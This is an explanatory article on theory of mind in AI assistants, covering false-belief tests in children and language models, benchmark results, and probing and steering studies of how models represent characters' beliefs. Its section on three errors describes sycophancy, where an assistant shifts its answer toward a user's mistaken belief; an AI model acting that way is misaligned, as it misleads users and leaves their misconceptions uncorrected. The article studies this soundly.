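# Theory of mind in AI assistants: keeping the user's beliefs and intentions apart from the assistant's own

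## What does it mean to model a user separately from one's own beliefs?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behavior. Psychologists first studied it in apes and children. Researchers now also study it in large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because an assistant needs something like it to help someone. The assistant has to track what is true, what the user believes, what the user wants, and how sure it can be that it has understood the user correctly.

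Suppose a user writes: "My function is slow because Python lists are linked lists. How do I switch to an array?"

In a linked list, each item holds the address of the next, so a program has to go through all the earlier items to reach the ten-thousandth. An array keeps its entries side by side in memory, so the program can go straight to any of them. Python lists are already arrays, so the user is asking to switch to something they already have. According to Python's design FAQ, CPython (the standard version of the language) stores references to a list's items in one contiguous block, so fetching an item takes the same time however long the list is.

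There are six things to keep apart here:

| | In the example | How the assistant gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | Python lists are arrays | From training or documentation |
| The user's belief | Lists are linked lists, and that makes the function slow | The user states it |
| The user's intention | Probably a faster function | Only the user knows it for certain |
| The literal instruction | Explain how to switch to an array | The user states it |
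| The assistant's reading of the intention | "Wants speed, would happily keep lists" | By inference |
| Its confidence in that reading | High, say 90% (an invented figure) | By estimate |

The user is wrong that Python lists are linked lists, but lists could still be slowing the function down for another reason. According to Python's *Time complexity of operations on built-in types*, inserting an item at the front of a list takes time proportional to the list's length, because every other item has to move. Checking whether a value is in a list also takes time proportional to its length, while checking a set takes, on average, the same short time whatever its size. A function that checks 10,000 values against a list of 10,000 may make 100 million comparisons, where a set would need about 10,000 lookups. An assistant that replied only "lists are arrays" would correct the user's mistake without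 helping to speed up the function.

Following the instruction to the letter might not help either. Python does have a separate `array` type, but checking whether it contains a value still means going through the items one by one. (If the function does arithmetic on millions of numbers, the arrays in the NumPy library might speed it up a lot. Then the instruction would be a good one, for a reason the user never gave.)

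To infer a user's intention from an instruction, the assistant has to consider what the user believes. Someone who wants speed and thinks lists are linked lists will ask for an array. The same request from someone who knows how lists work would suggest a different goal, perhaps passing numbers to a C library that needs them in one block of memory. An assistant that doesn't keep track of the first user's false belief is therefore likely to misread that user's intention.

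### Three errors

**Taking over the user's belief.** The assistant agrees that linked lists are slow to index and explains how to convert one. Researchers call this sycophancy when the assistant shifts its answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear, making it less accurate. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model no longer has access to the fact or still does and is going along with the user.

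A model that knows a fact can overlook what the user believes about it. For example, a user thinks a Python list is a linked list, but when someone asks the model what this user thinks a list is, it answers "an array", which is true of lists but wrong about the user. The error is harder to spot in ordinary conversation. The assistant gives sound advice about sets but never mentions linked lists, so the user keeps the misconception and may base the next decision on it.

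**Treating the inferred intention as certain.** The assistant decides that the user wants speed and rewrites the function around sets. Sets discard duplicates and do not keep items in order, so if the user needed either, the function is now fast and wrong. Or the user was doing an exercise on arrays and needed an array. With a reading that is right nine times in ten, this happens to one such user in ten, which matters little if the assistant only offers an explanation and rather more if it edits the code by itself. It could have asked whether the user needs an array as such. (There are formal ways to represent this uncertainty and to decide when asking is worth the trouble.)

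The later sections test each of these errors separately, since a model that avoids one can still commit the others.

### Where the idea comes from

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others makes it possible to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the same problem, in which the actor had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box before he could move it.

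Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah attributed two separate states to the actor, a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They also took seriously a simpler explanation, which they called empathy. On this account, Sarah understood the actor's purpose, put herself in his place, and picked what she would do, without needing any idea of what he knew. They argued that changing the actor and seeing whether her choices changed would tell the two explanations apart. An assistant can also put itself in the user's place. It knows how Python lists work, so it assumes the user does too, and reads the request as if it came from an expert.

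*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes a further problem, which several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, had noticed. An observer can often predict what someone will do by looking at the world and ignoring the person's mind. If someone is hungry and the chocolate is in the basket, they will probably look in the basket. Similarly, if the user had written "Python lists are arrays, so why is my function slow?", a model could correctly say what the user thinks a list is from its own knowledge of Python, without considering the user. Looking at the world and considering the person's mind give different answers only when the person's belief is false, which is why tests of theory of mind rely so heavily on false beliefs.

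Wimmer and Perner (1983) tested this with children aged three to nine, and PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry reports the results. The children watched a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone moved it while he was away, and the children had to point to where he would look when he came back. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting does not explain much of this, since when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of cases.

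In the next part of the stories, which is closer to what an assistant has to do, the character wanted either to mislead a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had answered the search question correctly also predicted, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one. The object was actually in the new place, so his attempt to mislead the rival would reveal it. To predict this, a child has to combine the character's intention with his false belief, much as an assistant has to combine the user's wish for speed with the linked-list belief to make sense of the request for an array.

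The best-known version of the test is the Sally-Anne task, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified in 1985 so that children with autism could take it. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because she believes the chocolate is still there. Most four-year-olds answer correctly, while younger children tend to choose the box. OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, reports that children across cultures move from mostly wrong to mostly right answers, though they do so earlier in some places than in others.

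Bloom and German thought psychologists relied too heavily on the Sally-Anne task. To pass, a child must follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail when an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows, even though that task involves no false belief. Failure is therefore weak evidence about a child's theory of mind. Success is stronger evidence, at least for a small child or a chimpanzee, but it is harder to interpret in a language model because the Sally-Anne story may appear many times in its training text.

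They also pointed out that much mind-reading doesn't involve false beliefs. In a study by O'Neill, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and gestured towards it more often if their parent had been out of the room when someone put it there. The children were adjusting to what the parent did not know. An assistant does something similar when it explains the word "contiguous" to a beginner, and a false-belief test would not measure this.

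### Beliefs about beliefs

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* illustrates the levels with a newspaper. If David thinks there is a newspaper on the table, his reasoning is zero-order, because it is only about the world. If he thinks Jessica knows it is there, his reasoning is first-order, because he attributes a state of mind to her. If he thinks Jack believes that Jessica knows it is there, his reasoning is second-order.

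A second-order test needs a slightly longer story. In the one from *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Ayla moves a chocolate from a drawer to a toy box. Murat sees her through the window, but she does not notice him. The correct answer to where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate is the drawer. A child who says "the toy box" may have considered only where the chocolate is, or only where Murat believes it is. The answer does not reveal which, because both are the toy box.

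In the Python case, "the user believes lists are linked lists" is a first-order attribution. The user probably also believes that the assistant believes this too, which is a second-order attribution. They mention the claim in passing and go on to the request, without arguing for it or asking whether it is right, as people do with things they expect the other person to accept. If the assistant then helps without comment, the user has some reason to take the silence as agreement.

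In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied both levels using a game in which the model takes part instead of only reading about characters. People and language models (versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT) played an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer-run employer chooses whether to inspect. A player who estimates the employer's habits from past rounds has a first-order belief, and one who also allows for the employer studying the player's own habits has a second-order belief.

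### What "belief" means for a language model

All this talk of what a model "believes" needs a definition that someone can measure. The usual one is operational. The assistant's own belief is what the model treats as true when nobody's opinion is in the prompt. An attributed belief is what it represents someone else as believing. For the Python case, a researcher could measure both with three questions:

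- With no user message in the prompt, how does CPython store a list? The answer gives the model's own belief.
- With the user's message in the prompt, what does this user think a list is? This gives the attributed belief.
- With the message still there, how does CPython store a list? If the answer has moved from "an array" towards "a linked list", the user's belief has leaked into the model's account of the facts.

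None of this requires a view on whether the model is conscious.

Correct answers don't prove that a model is tracking someone's beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short stories in which two characters paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. In 87% of cases, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, named the colour the observer had seen. But its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter came last in the text, because much of its score came from repeating the most recent colour. Sohail and colleagues similarly note that a person and a model can make identical choices in their games by different processes. They compared how well three mathematical models of a player predicted the choices: one that learns only from its own payoffs, one with first-order beliefs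 and one with second-order beliefs. The one with second-order beliefs fitted the human players best. This comparison is better evidence than a score, though it still infers the process from the choices.

Whether any such state should be called a "belief" is disputed. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which Steele and colleagues cite: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the state should be right most of the time, fit with the model's other states (a model confident that lists are arrays should doubt that they are linked lists), work the same way for programming as for geography, and inform the model's answers. A model could meet only some of these conditions. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether their models meet them, and claim only to have found internal states that control what a model answers about a character's belief. This is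 enough for most questions about assistants, because an assistant that endorses a user's misconception misleads the user whether or not it "really" believed it.

### Looking inside the model

An assistant's user model, or its representation of the user, can be stored in two places. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that builds the model's prompts, calls outside tools and keeps state between steps. The harness can store notes about the user as text, which anyone with access can read. Whatever the model itself infers about the user is in its activations, which take more effort to read.

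**Activations** are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes a text. A language model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for every token at each of its layers. In a model with seven billion parameters, each list has roughly 4,000 numbers. The parameters stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the text, so anything the model has inferred about this user while reading the message must be in the activations. But a single activation rarely has a meaning that a person can name, and outsiders cannot access the activations of closed models. Steele and colleagues could therefore test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 only through their answers. Most evidence from activations comes from open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and it mostly concerns the beliefs of characters in stories, not users.

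**A linear probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the model's activations. Write *h* for the list of activations at one token. The probe learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and converts the weighted sum *w·h + b* into a probability, for instance that the user thinks Python lists are linked lists. If the probe predicts well on messages it was not trained on, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it. The probe also may not have found a belief, since one trained on carelessly chosen messages may just detect the words "linked list". A fair test would include users who write "my colleague thinks Python lists are linked lists, and I keep telling him they aren't".

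**Patching** tests for causes by copying some of a model's activations from one text's run into another's and checking whether the answer changes. Steele and colleagues did this with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue". They took a second sentence in which the colour was red and copied only one small component of its activations into the blue run at the moment of answering. The model then answered that Anna thinks the cup is red. If *P* picks out the component, *h* comes from the blue run and *h′* from the red one, the patched activations are *h − Ph + Ph′*. Swapping a randomly chosen component of the same size did not change the answer, so the effect depended on which component they swapped.

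For the Python user, the second text might come from someone who thinks lists are hash tables. If the swap changed what the model reports about the user's belief, the copied component would be one cause of that report. To tell the user's belief apart from the model's own, researchers would also need to check whether the model's answer about how lists really work stayed the same. They search for the component that best changes the answer when swapped, and a flexible enough search can find one that the model does not normally rely on. Steele and colleagues guard against this by keeping the component simple and testing it on sentences they left out of the search, but they call their small set of sentence templates a limitation.

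**Steering** pushes the activations in a chosen direction without copying them from another run. A common method is to average the activations over many messages from beginners, subtract the average over messages from experts, and add a multiple of the difference while the model is answering. The activations *h* become *h + αv*, where *v* is the difference and *α* sets the strength. If the assistant then starts to explain what an array is, the direction influences how it treats its user. But beginners may also write shorter and more apologetic messages than experts, and *v* will include those differences too. Too large an *α* produces garbled text. Steering also shows what the model *can* respond to, which may differ from what it relies on without steering. To test what it relies on, researchers can delete a component during an ordinary run and check whether the behaviour suffers, as Steele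 and colleagues did for some of the components they had found.

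## Do language models pass false-belief tests, and what does passing show?

Language models began passing the standard false-belief stories in the early 2020s. Researchers still disagree about what this shows, because small changes to the stories made the models fail.

### The first passes and the altered stories

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to earlier models. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The May 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, which he compared to the performance of children aged three and a half, and the January 2022 version solved 70%, about the level of six-year-olds. Nobody had designed the models to do this, and Kosinski explained the results as a by-product of learning to predict text. Text often describes people who believe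 different things, so a model that tracks their beliefs should predict the text better.

Some of the stories followed the Sally-Anne pattern, and others used a container with the wrong label. In one of the label stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, but she reads the label. Asked to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. "Chocolate" is the correct answer because Sam knows only what the label says.

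Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, kept most of the wording and changed what Sam knows:

| Version of the story | What Sam has to go on | Right answer | GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The label | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | She can see the popcorn | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing | Neither | 98% |
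| A friend told her it is popcorn, and she believes the friend | The friend's word | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Her own memory | Popcorn | 87% |

The transparent bag is the clearest case. Sam can see the popcorn, so the label should no longer matter to her. A model that works out her belief from what she has seen must change its answer, but GPT-3.5 kept it, as a model would if it had learned something like "the character believes the label." The other versions are a little less clear. If Sam can neither read nor see into the bag, she has no reason to believe it holds chocolate or popcorn, so neither word was a good answer, though 98% confidence was still far too high. A determined defender of GPT-3.5 could also argue that Sam stopped believing her friend once she read the label.

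GPT-3.5 did better on the transparent bag when the prompt said that Sam is delighted with her find and then ended with "She loves eating". It gave "popcorn" a 58% probability and "chocolate" 36%. But an accidental double space in an earlier version of the prompt had made "chocolate" the more likely word, which shouldn't happen if the answer reflects a belief about Sam.

GPT-3.5 failed altered Sally-Anne stories in the same way. In the original version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly expected John to look in the basket. Ullman then had both men leave and come back, and asked where Mark thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had put the cat in the box himself.

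Ullman thought that a few failures should outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails at 213 × 261. It would be odd to say that it knows 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the small products and never learned the method. He also thought that even if a future model passed every variation, this would not settle whether it has theory of mind, because it would have read far more than any child.

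### The shortcut objection

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) turned Ullman's examples into a larger test. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. The objection is that language models may similarly respond to surface features of false-belief stories that usually go with the right answer.

They tested 15 models on six kinds of task. On stories about moved objects, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the standard version, but 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the object sat *on* the containers, where the returning character could see it. An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two altered versions. The newer model was better at the standard story but worse when the character could see where the object was, as one would expect if it had learned the standard plot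 more firmly. These percentages come from few stories, since the whole object-transfer set has 73 examples across five versions.

However, GPT-4 got 83.3% right when someone told the character that the object had moved, which was better than earlier models, so it wasn't just repeating the plot. Shapira and colleagues also suggest less damning reasons for the failures. People rarely write stories in which a character finds a mislabelled bag and the label doesn't affect the plot, so a model trained on their writing will treat the label as important. Training a model to be helpful may add to this by teaching it to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant.

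Kosinski responded by making his test harder. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each of the 40 tasks has eight scenarios. One is the false-belief story, and three are close copies in which the character ends up with a true belief, for instance because she looks inside the bag. The other four repeat these with the two objects swapped. The model answers two questions about each scenario and solves the task only if all 16 answers are right. Guessing at random between the two objects would solve about one task in 65,000, and a model that always names the object on the label would fail every task.

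Scores dropped, with GPT-3.5 solving 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solving 75%, a level Kosinski again compared to that of six-year-olds. A research assistant had written the original stories in August 2021, just before the cut-off of the models' training data, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. They could still have learned the general plot, but the true-belief copies make plot-matching a much weaker explanation of GPT-4's 75% than of the early scores.

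### From stories to conversations

A story's narrator may also more or less tell the reader what a character believes, for example by writing that Carlos did not see the apple move. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses conversations. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee while her friends talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey comes back, and the conversation moves on. The model must then say what breed Kailey would think the dog is. She doesn't know, so a model that answers "a golden retriever" has confused what it read with what she heard.

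The test has 256 such conversations and about 10,000 questions. Kim and colleagues wrote a set of questions about each piece of information, such as what Kailey believes, who could say what breed the dog is, and whether David knows. The answers all depend on who was there at the time, so a model that tracks this should get the whole set right. GPT-4, with instructions to reason step by step, got 26.6% of the sets entirely right. Llama-2 70B got 0.4%, and people got 87.5%.

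This kind of scoring is harsh, because someone who is right 90% of the time on each of five independent questions will get all five right only 59% of the time. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because the human volunteers answered only three types of question and only 32 sets. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain. GPT-4 scored between 86% and 90% on the yes-or-no questions about who knew what (without step-by-step reasoning), so a test with only those questions would have made it look much better.

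When models had to list everyone who knew something, their most common mistake was to include people who didn't know it. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this mistake, but most models then left out more of the people who did know. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from models assuming more often that people don't know things.

### People fail altered stories too

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 70B with 1,907 people on a range of tests. The people and all three models scored close to perfect on standard false-belief stories. These included stories newly written by the researchers, so memory of the published ones doesn't explain the result.

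The GPT models and 757 people then took tests with Ullman-style alterations. The GPT models again did badly, but the people also failed on half of the alterations.

This weakens the sceptical argument. People have a theory of mind, so if they fail an altered story, failing it can't prove that a model has none. A reader may skim past the word "transparent" or assume that the story will go the way such stories usually do. Strachan and colleagues point out that the alterations also change the physics of the scene, so an error may come from overlooking that one can see through glass, not from misjudging beliefs. But the human result doesn't explain away all of the models' failures, since people passed the other half of the altered stories. It also leaves open how the models pass the standard stories, which could still be by a shortcut, even if people take the same one.

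Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the exact step at which GPT-4 goes wrong. They took stories with a transparent container and spelled out one more inference at a time:

| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
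| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, but saying that the character recognises the contents raised it sharply. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to make the everyday inference that someone who looks at a see-through container will know what is in it. This fits Kosinski's open-bag example, in which GPT-4 answered correctly 88.5% of the time after Sam had opened the bag and looked inside.

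However, "recognises what is inside" comes very close to stating her belief. A sceptic could say that GPT-4 succeeded once it no longer had to infer that belief. Working out what someone knows from what they could see is a large part of theory of mind, and users don't usually tell an assistant what they know.

### Letting a program look for the hard stories

Ullman wrote his variations by hand, and he worried that a large published set would end up in the next model's training data. Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore theory of mind*, avoided part of this problem with ExploreToM, a program that generates new stories and searches for ones that a particular model gets wrong.

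In the program, a character can enter or leave a room, move an object, or tell someone something in private. After each action, the program updates where everything is and what each character believes. Suppose Sally leaves, Anne moves the chocolate from the basket to the box, and Bob then tells Sally by phone. The program records that Sally now believes the chocolate is in the box, and that Anne, who doesn't know about the call, still believes Sally thinks it is in the basket. It can compute the right answer to any question about the story, so nobody has to label the stories by hand.

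It then builds stories one action at a time. At each step it tests the target model with questions about the unfinished stories, estimates which stories are likely to lead to more errors, and extends those first. (This is a version of A*, a standard search algorithm.) A language model then turns the list of actions into ordinary prose. Accuracy fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B.

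The scores show that in 2024 a program could find many failures in models that were near perfect on the standard stories. They aren't estimates of how often the models misjudge characters in general, since the search selects stories because a model fails on them. A similar search would also make people look worse than they are. The same generator can also produce training data.

### Larger samples and more detailed answers

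Most of this evidence came from a few closed models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 41 models with public weights, from five families. It used 192 passages, made up of 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The stories follow the Sally-Anne pattern, except that in half of them the first character sees the object being moved, so a model that always names the original place gets half the answers wrong.

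Each passage stops just before the place name, as in "John looks for the book in the". Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible endings:

log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

The number is positive if the model favours the original place. If the model is sensitive to what John knows, the number should be lower when John saw the move. (It can be sensitive in this sense and still give many wrong answers, for example if it leans so strongly towards the original place that the number stays positive either way.)

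Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to what a character knows, all of them in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, and people reached 82.7%. Accuracy tended to rise by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The models were fairly small and completed a sentence without reasoning first, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest assistants can do. They are more useful for studying where the ability comes from. Predicting text does seem to produce some sensitivity to what a character knows, but the effect was smaller in every model than in people.

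The wording of the question also mattered. People and models were both more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", and the effect was about as large in people as in models. We often say that someone "thinks" something when we suspect they are wrong, and the models could have learned this from text. So always asking what a character "thinks" makes both people and models more likely to give the correct answer in false-belief stories.

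A model can also answer the final question correctly while misunderstanding other beliefs in the story. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is. Bob missed the move, so he should think that she also believes it is in the box. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) therefore has models write out the beliefs of everyone in a story, then label each belief by whether it is true, who has access to the information, whether the person saw, heard or inferred it, and four further properties. The test covers 895 stories and 22,343 beliefs.

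The best labelling accuracy was 85.95%. Extracting the beliefs was harder, with a best F1 score of 61.63%. F1 combines precision (how many of the beliefs the model lists are right) with recall (how many of the right ones it lists):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model scores 60% if it lists 60% of the expected beliefs and 60% of what it lists is correct. Models had particular trouble deciding which facts in the story each character knew, and they made the same kind of mistake with Kailey and the dog.

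Extracting beliefs from a short story has no single correct answer, though. One reader might list ten beliefs and another thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers for the full set, after Bawatneh and colleagues had checked its work against human annotations of 21 other stories. A model may therefore score low partly because it selected different beliefs to list than Claude did.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

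Nearly all of these tests ask a model to state what someone believes or to predict where they will look. An assistant also has to act on the answer. Riemer and colleagues (2025) call the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. An assistant with literal theory of mind could report, if asked, that the user thinks Python lists are linked lists. With functional theory of mind, it would also anticipate that the user will avoid lists in the rest of their code, and would correct the misconception before that happens.

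*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a literal task and a functional task, both based on real conversations between people from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In the literal task, a model reads part of a conversation and chooses the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how much they trust the other person. In the functional task, the model sees the correct descriptions but not the conversation, and chooses which of four continuations came next.

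Most of the 14 models got at least 80% on the literal task. On the functional task, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with about 83%. Weaker models' scores rose by as much as 76 points when Yadav and colleagues gave them Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning.

So literal success doesn't guarantee functional success, at least on this test. It's unclear how far this carries over to an assistant, because the functional task is rather artificial and an assistant normally has the conversation in front of it. Scores rose steadily as Yadav and colleagues restored the conversation. They attribute the rise to models matching topics instead of reasoning about the speaker, which is plausible, but a sensible listener would also use the context. The task may be ambiguous as well. The human checkers agreed with each other much less about it than about the literal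 task, and only 54.3% of the items survived the checks, although an expert got every item right on a sample of 20. Most models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, while models such as Gemini 3 Pro could reason internally, so some of Gemini's lead may come from that reasoning. Yadav and colleagues cite two other benchmarks that found a similar gap with the context left in, which makes it less likely that the gap is purely a product of their design.

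Games test functional theory of mind more directly, since a player who predicts an opponent well should win more. In the work-or-shirk game from the previous section, Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less. When they had the models predict the employer's choice before making their own, GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, close to people's average of about 27.

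GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, so it may have been able to predict its opponent's choices all along and only needed a reminder to use that ability. But payoffs also rose for DeepSeek and Gemini, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Without the extra instruction, DeepSeek had chosen to shirk almost every time. Some of its gain probably came from breaking this habit, and any reason to vary its choices might have had the same effect.

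Sohail and colleagues also used rock-paper-scissors, with computer opponents at three levels of sophistication. The simplest did not reason about the player's beliefs, and the most advanced used second-order reasoning. GPT-5 beat the human average at every level and did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. But the conditions favoured GPT-5, which had the history of the game in its prompt and could reason before answering. People had three seconds to choose in each round and had to remember the earlier rounds.

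*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether a model can bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored 46 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. People scored 21 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 25 lower than GPT-5. The gap between literal and functional theory of mind therefore looks more like a weakness of particular models than a fixed limit of language models. The models compared here date from 2025 or earlier, and labs have since released stronger ones, so the best scores are probably out of date.

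Passing a false-belief test doesn't settle whether a model is reasoning about minds or doing something more general. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B handles false beliefs partly with mechanisms that also handle out-of-date photographs, which would be neither memorisation nor a dedicated theory of mind.

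### The believer is a character, not the user

For an assistant, the main limitation is whose belief these tests ask about. Sam, John and Kailey are characters, and they never talk to the model. A model can say that Sam is wrong about the popcorn without contradicting anyone. If the user is the one who is wrong, a correct answer may mean disagreeing with the person it is trying to help. (KaBLE, a benchmark that includes beliefs stated in the first person, comes closer to this.)

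The stories in false-belief tests also give the model the facts it needs. In the story about Sam, the model reads in the first line that the bag contains popcorn, so it only has to keep this apart from what Sam believes. When a user writes that Python lists are linked lists, the assistant has to know already that this is false, and to notice the mistake while answering a question about something else. The model can also tell from the test question, "What does Sam believe?", that Sam's belief matters. An assistant rarely gets this cue, because users rarely ask it what they themselves believe.

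A false-belief test also gives the model information that the character lacks, about the popcorn, the cat or the golden retriever. An assistant often has less information than its user, who knows what the code is for, what they have already tried and what they would count as a good answer. The assistant has to infer all this from a few lines of text. A model could therefore pass every one of these tests and still misread what its user wants.

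## How does a model keep a character's belief apart from the facts?

A model that expects Sally to look in the basket may have worked out what she saw, or it may have recognised the plot. Researchers can rarely tell which from its answers, so since 2024 several groups have looked for the belief itself in the activations of open models. Their results suggest that a model stores the details of a story once, along with who did what, and picks out the relevant detail when asked a question, rather than keeping a separate copy of the world for each character. All these experiments test beliefs held by characters in short texts, not by the user.

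### Reading a belief from the activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, began with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement follows the story, saying either that the pitcher contains oat milk or that it contains almond milk.

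Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on each attention head's activations at the end of the statement to predict whether the statement is true and whether Noor would think so. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a model of this size has about a thousand. Probes on many heads predicted the truth accurately. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at Noor's view, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers predicted it correctly more than 80% of the time.

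Where a linear probe could predict Noor's view, the model must already have combined the statement about the milk with whether she saw the swap. She would agree with "almond milk" if she saw the swap and with "oat milk" if she missed it, so neither clue predicts her view on its own. A linear probe only adds up evidence, and no sum of the two clues gives the right answer in all four cases. The truth is easier to predict, because "almond milk" is true in both versions. Zhu and colleagues describe this as predicting the model's own belief, but a probe could get it right by comparing the statement with the last milk in the story.

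To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers steered the heads they had identified with probes. Without steering, Mistral answered 95% of questions correctly when the character had seen the change and 33% when the character had missed it. Steering the activations towards "the character believes this, but it is false" raised accuracy to 66% when the character had missed the change, but lowered it to 85% when the character had seen it. Steering in random directions had almost no effect, and neither did steering towards "the character believes this" alone.

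The same steering method helped DeepSeek-7B less. Its score on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but its score on true beliefs fell from 73% to 63%, and the share of stories it got right in both versions only rose from 37% to 38%. This pattern would be expected if steering had made the model more likely to assume that characters miss things. Mistral's gain is harder to explain that way, because the share of stories it got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%.

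*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the facts of the story with 95% accuracy even in the smallest model. Their accuracy on the character's belief depended much more on the model. It was about 60% in Pythia-12B and 80% in Llama-2-13B, which had trained on nearly seven times as much text. Training a model to chat and follow instructions also raised this accuracy, by up to 29 percentage points at 7 billion parameters but hardly at all at 70 billion.

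A probe with thousands of weights can find patterns in noise, so Bortoletto and colleagues added two controls. They shuffled the labels, and accuracy fell to chance. They also compressed the activations to far fewer numbers before training, and the probe kept most of its accuracy. Both results make overfitting less likely. They don't rule out a probe that relies on a subtle cue in the wording, because shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and such cues.

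The representation of the character's belief was also fragile. Probes for it became less accurate when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added an irrelevant second statement, while probes for the facts still scored around 95% or better. An assistant's prompt usually contains far more irrelevant text than this, so a probe that works on stories without such text may do worse on real conversations.

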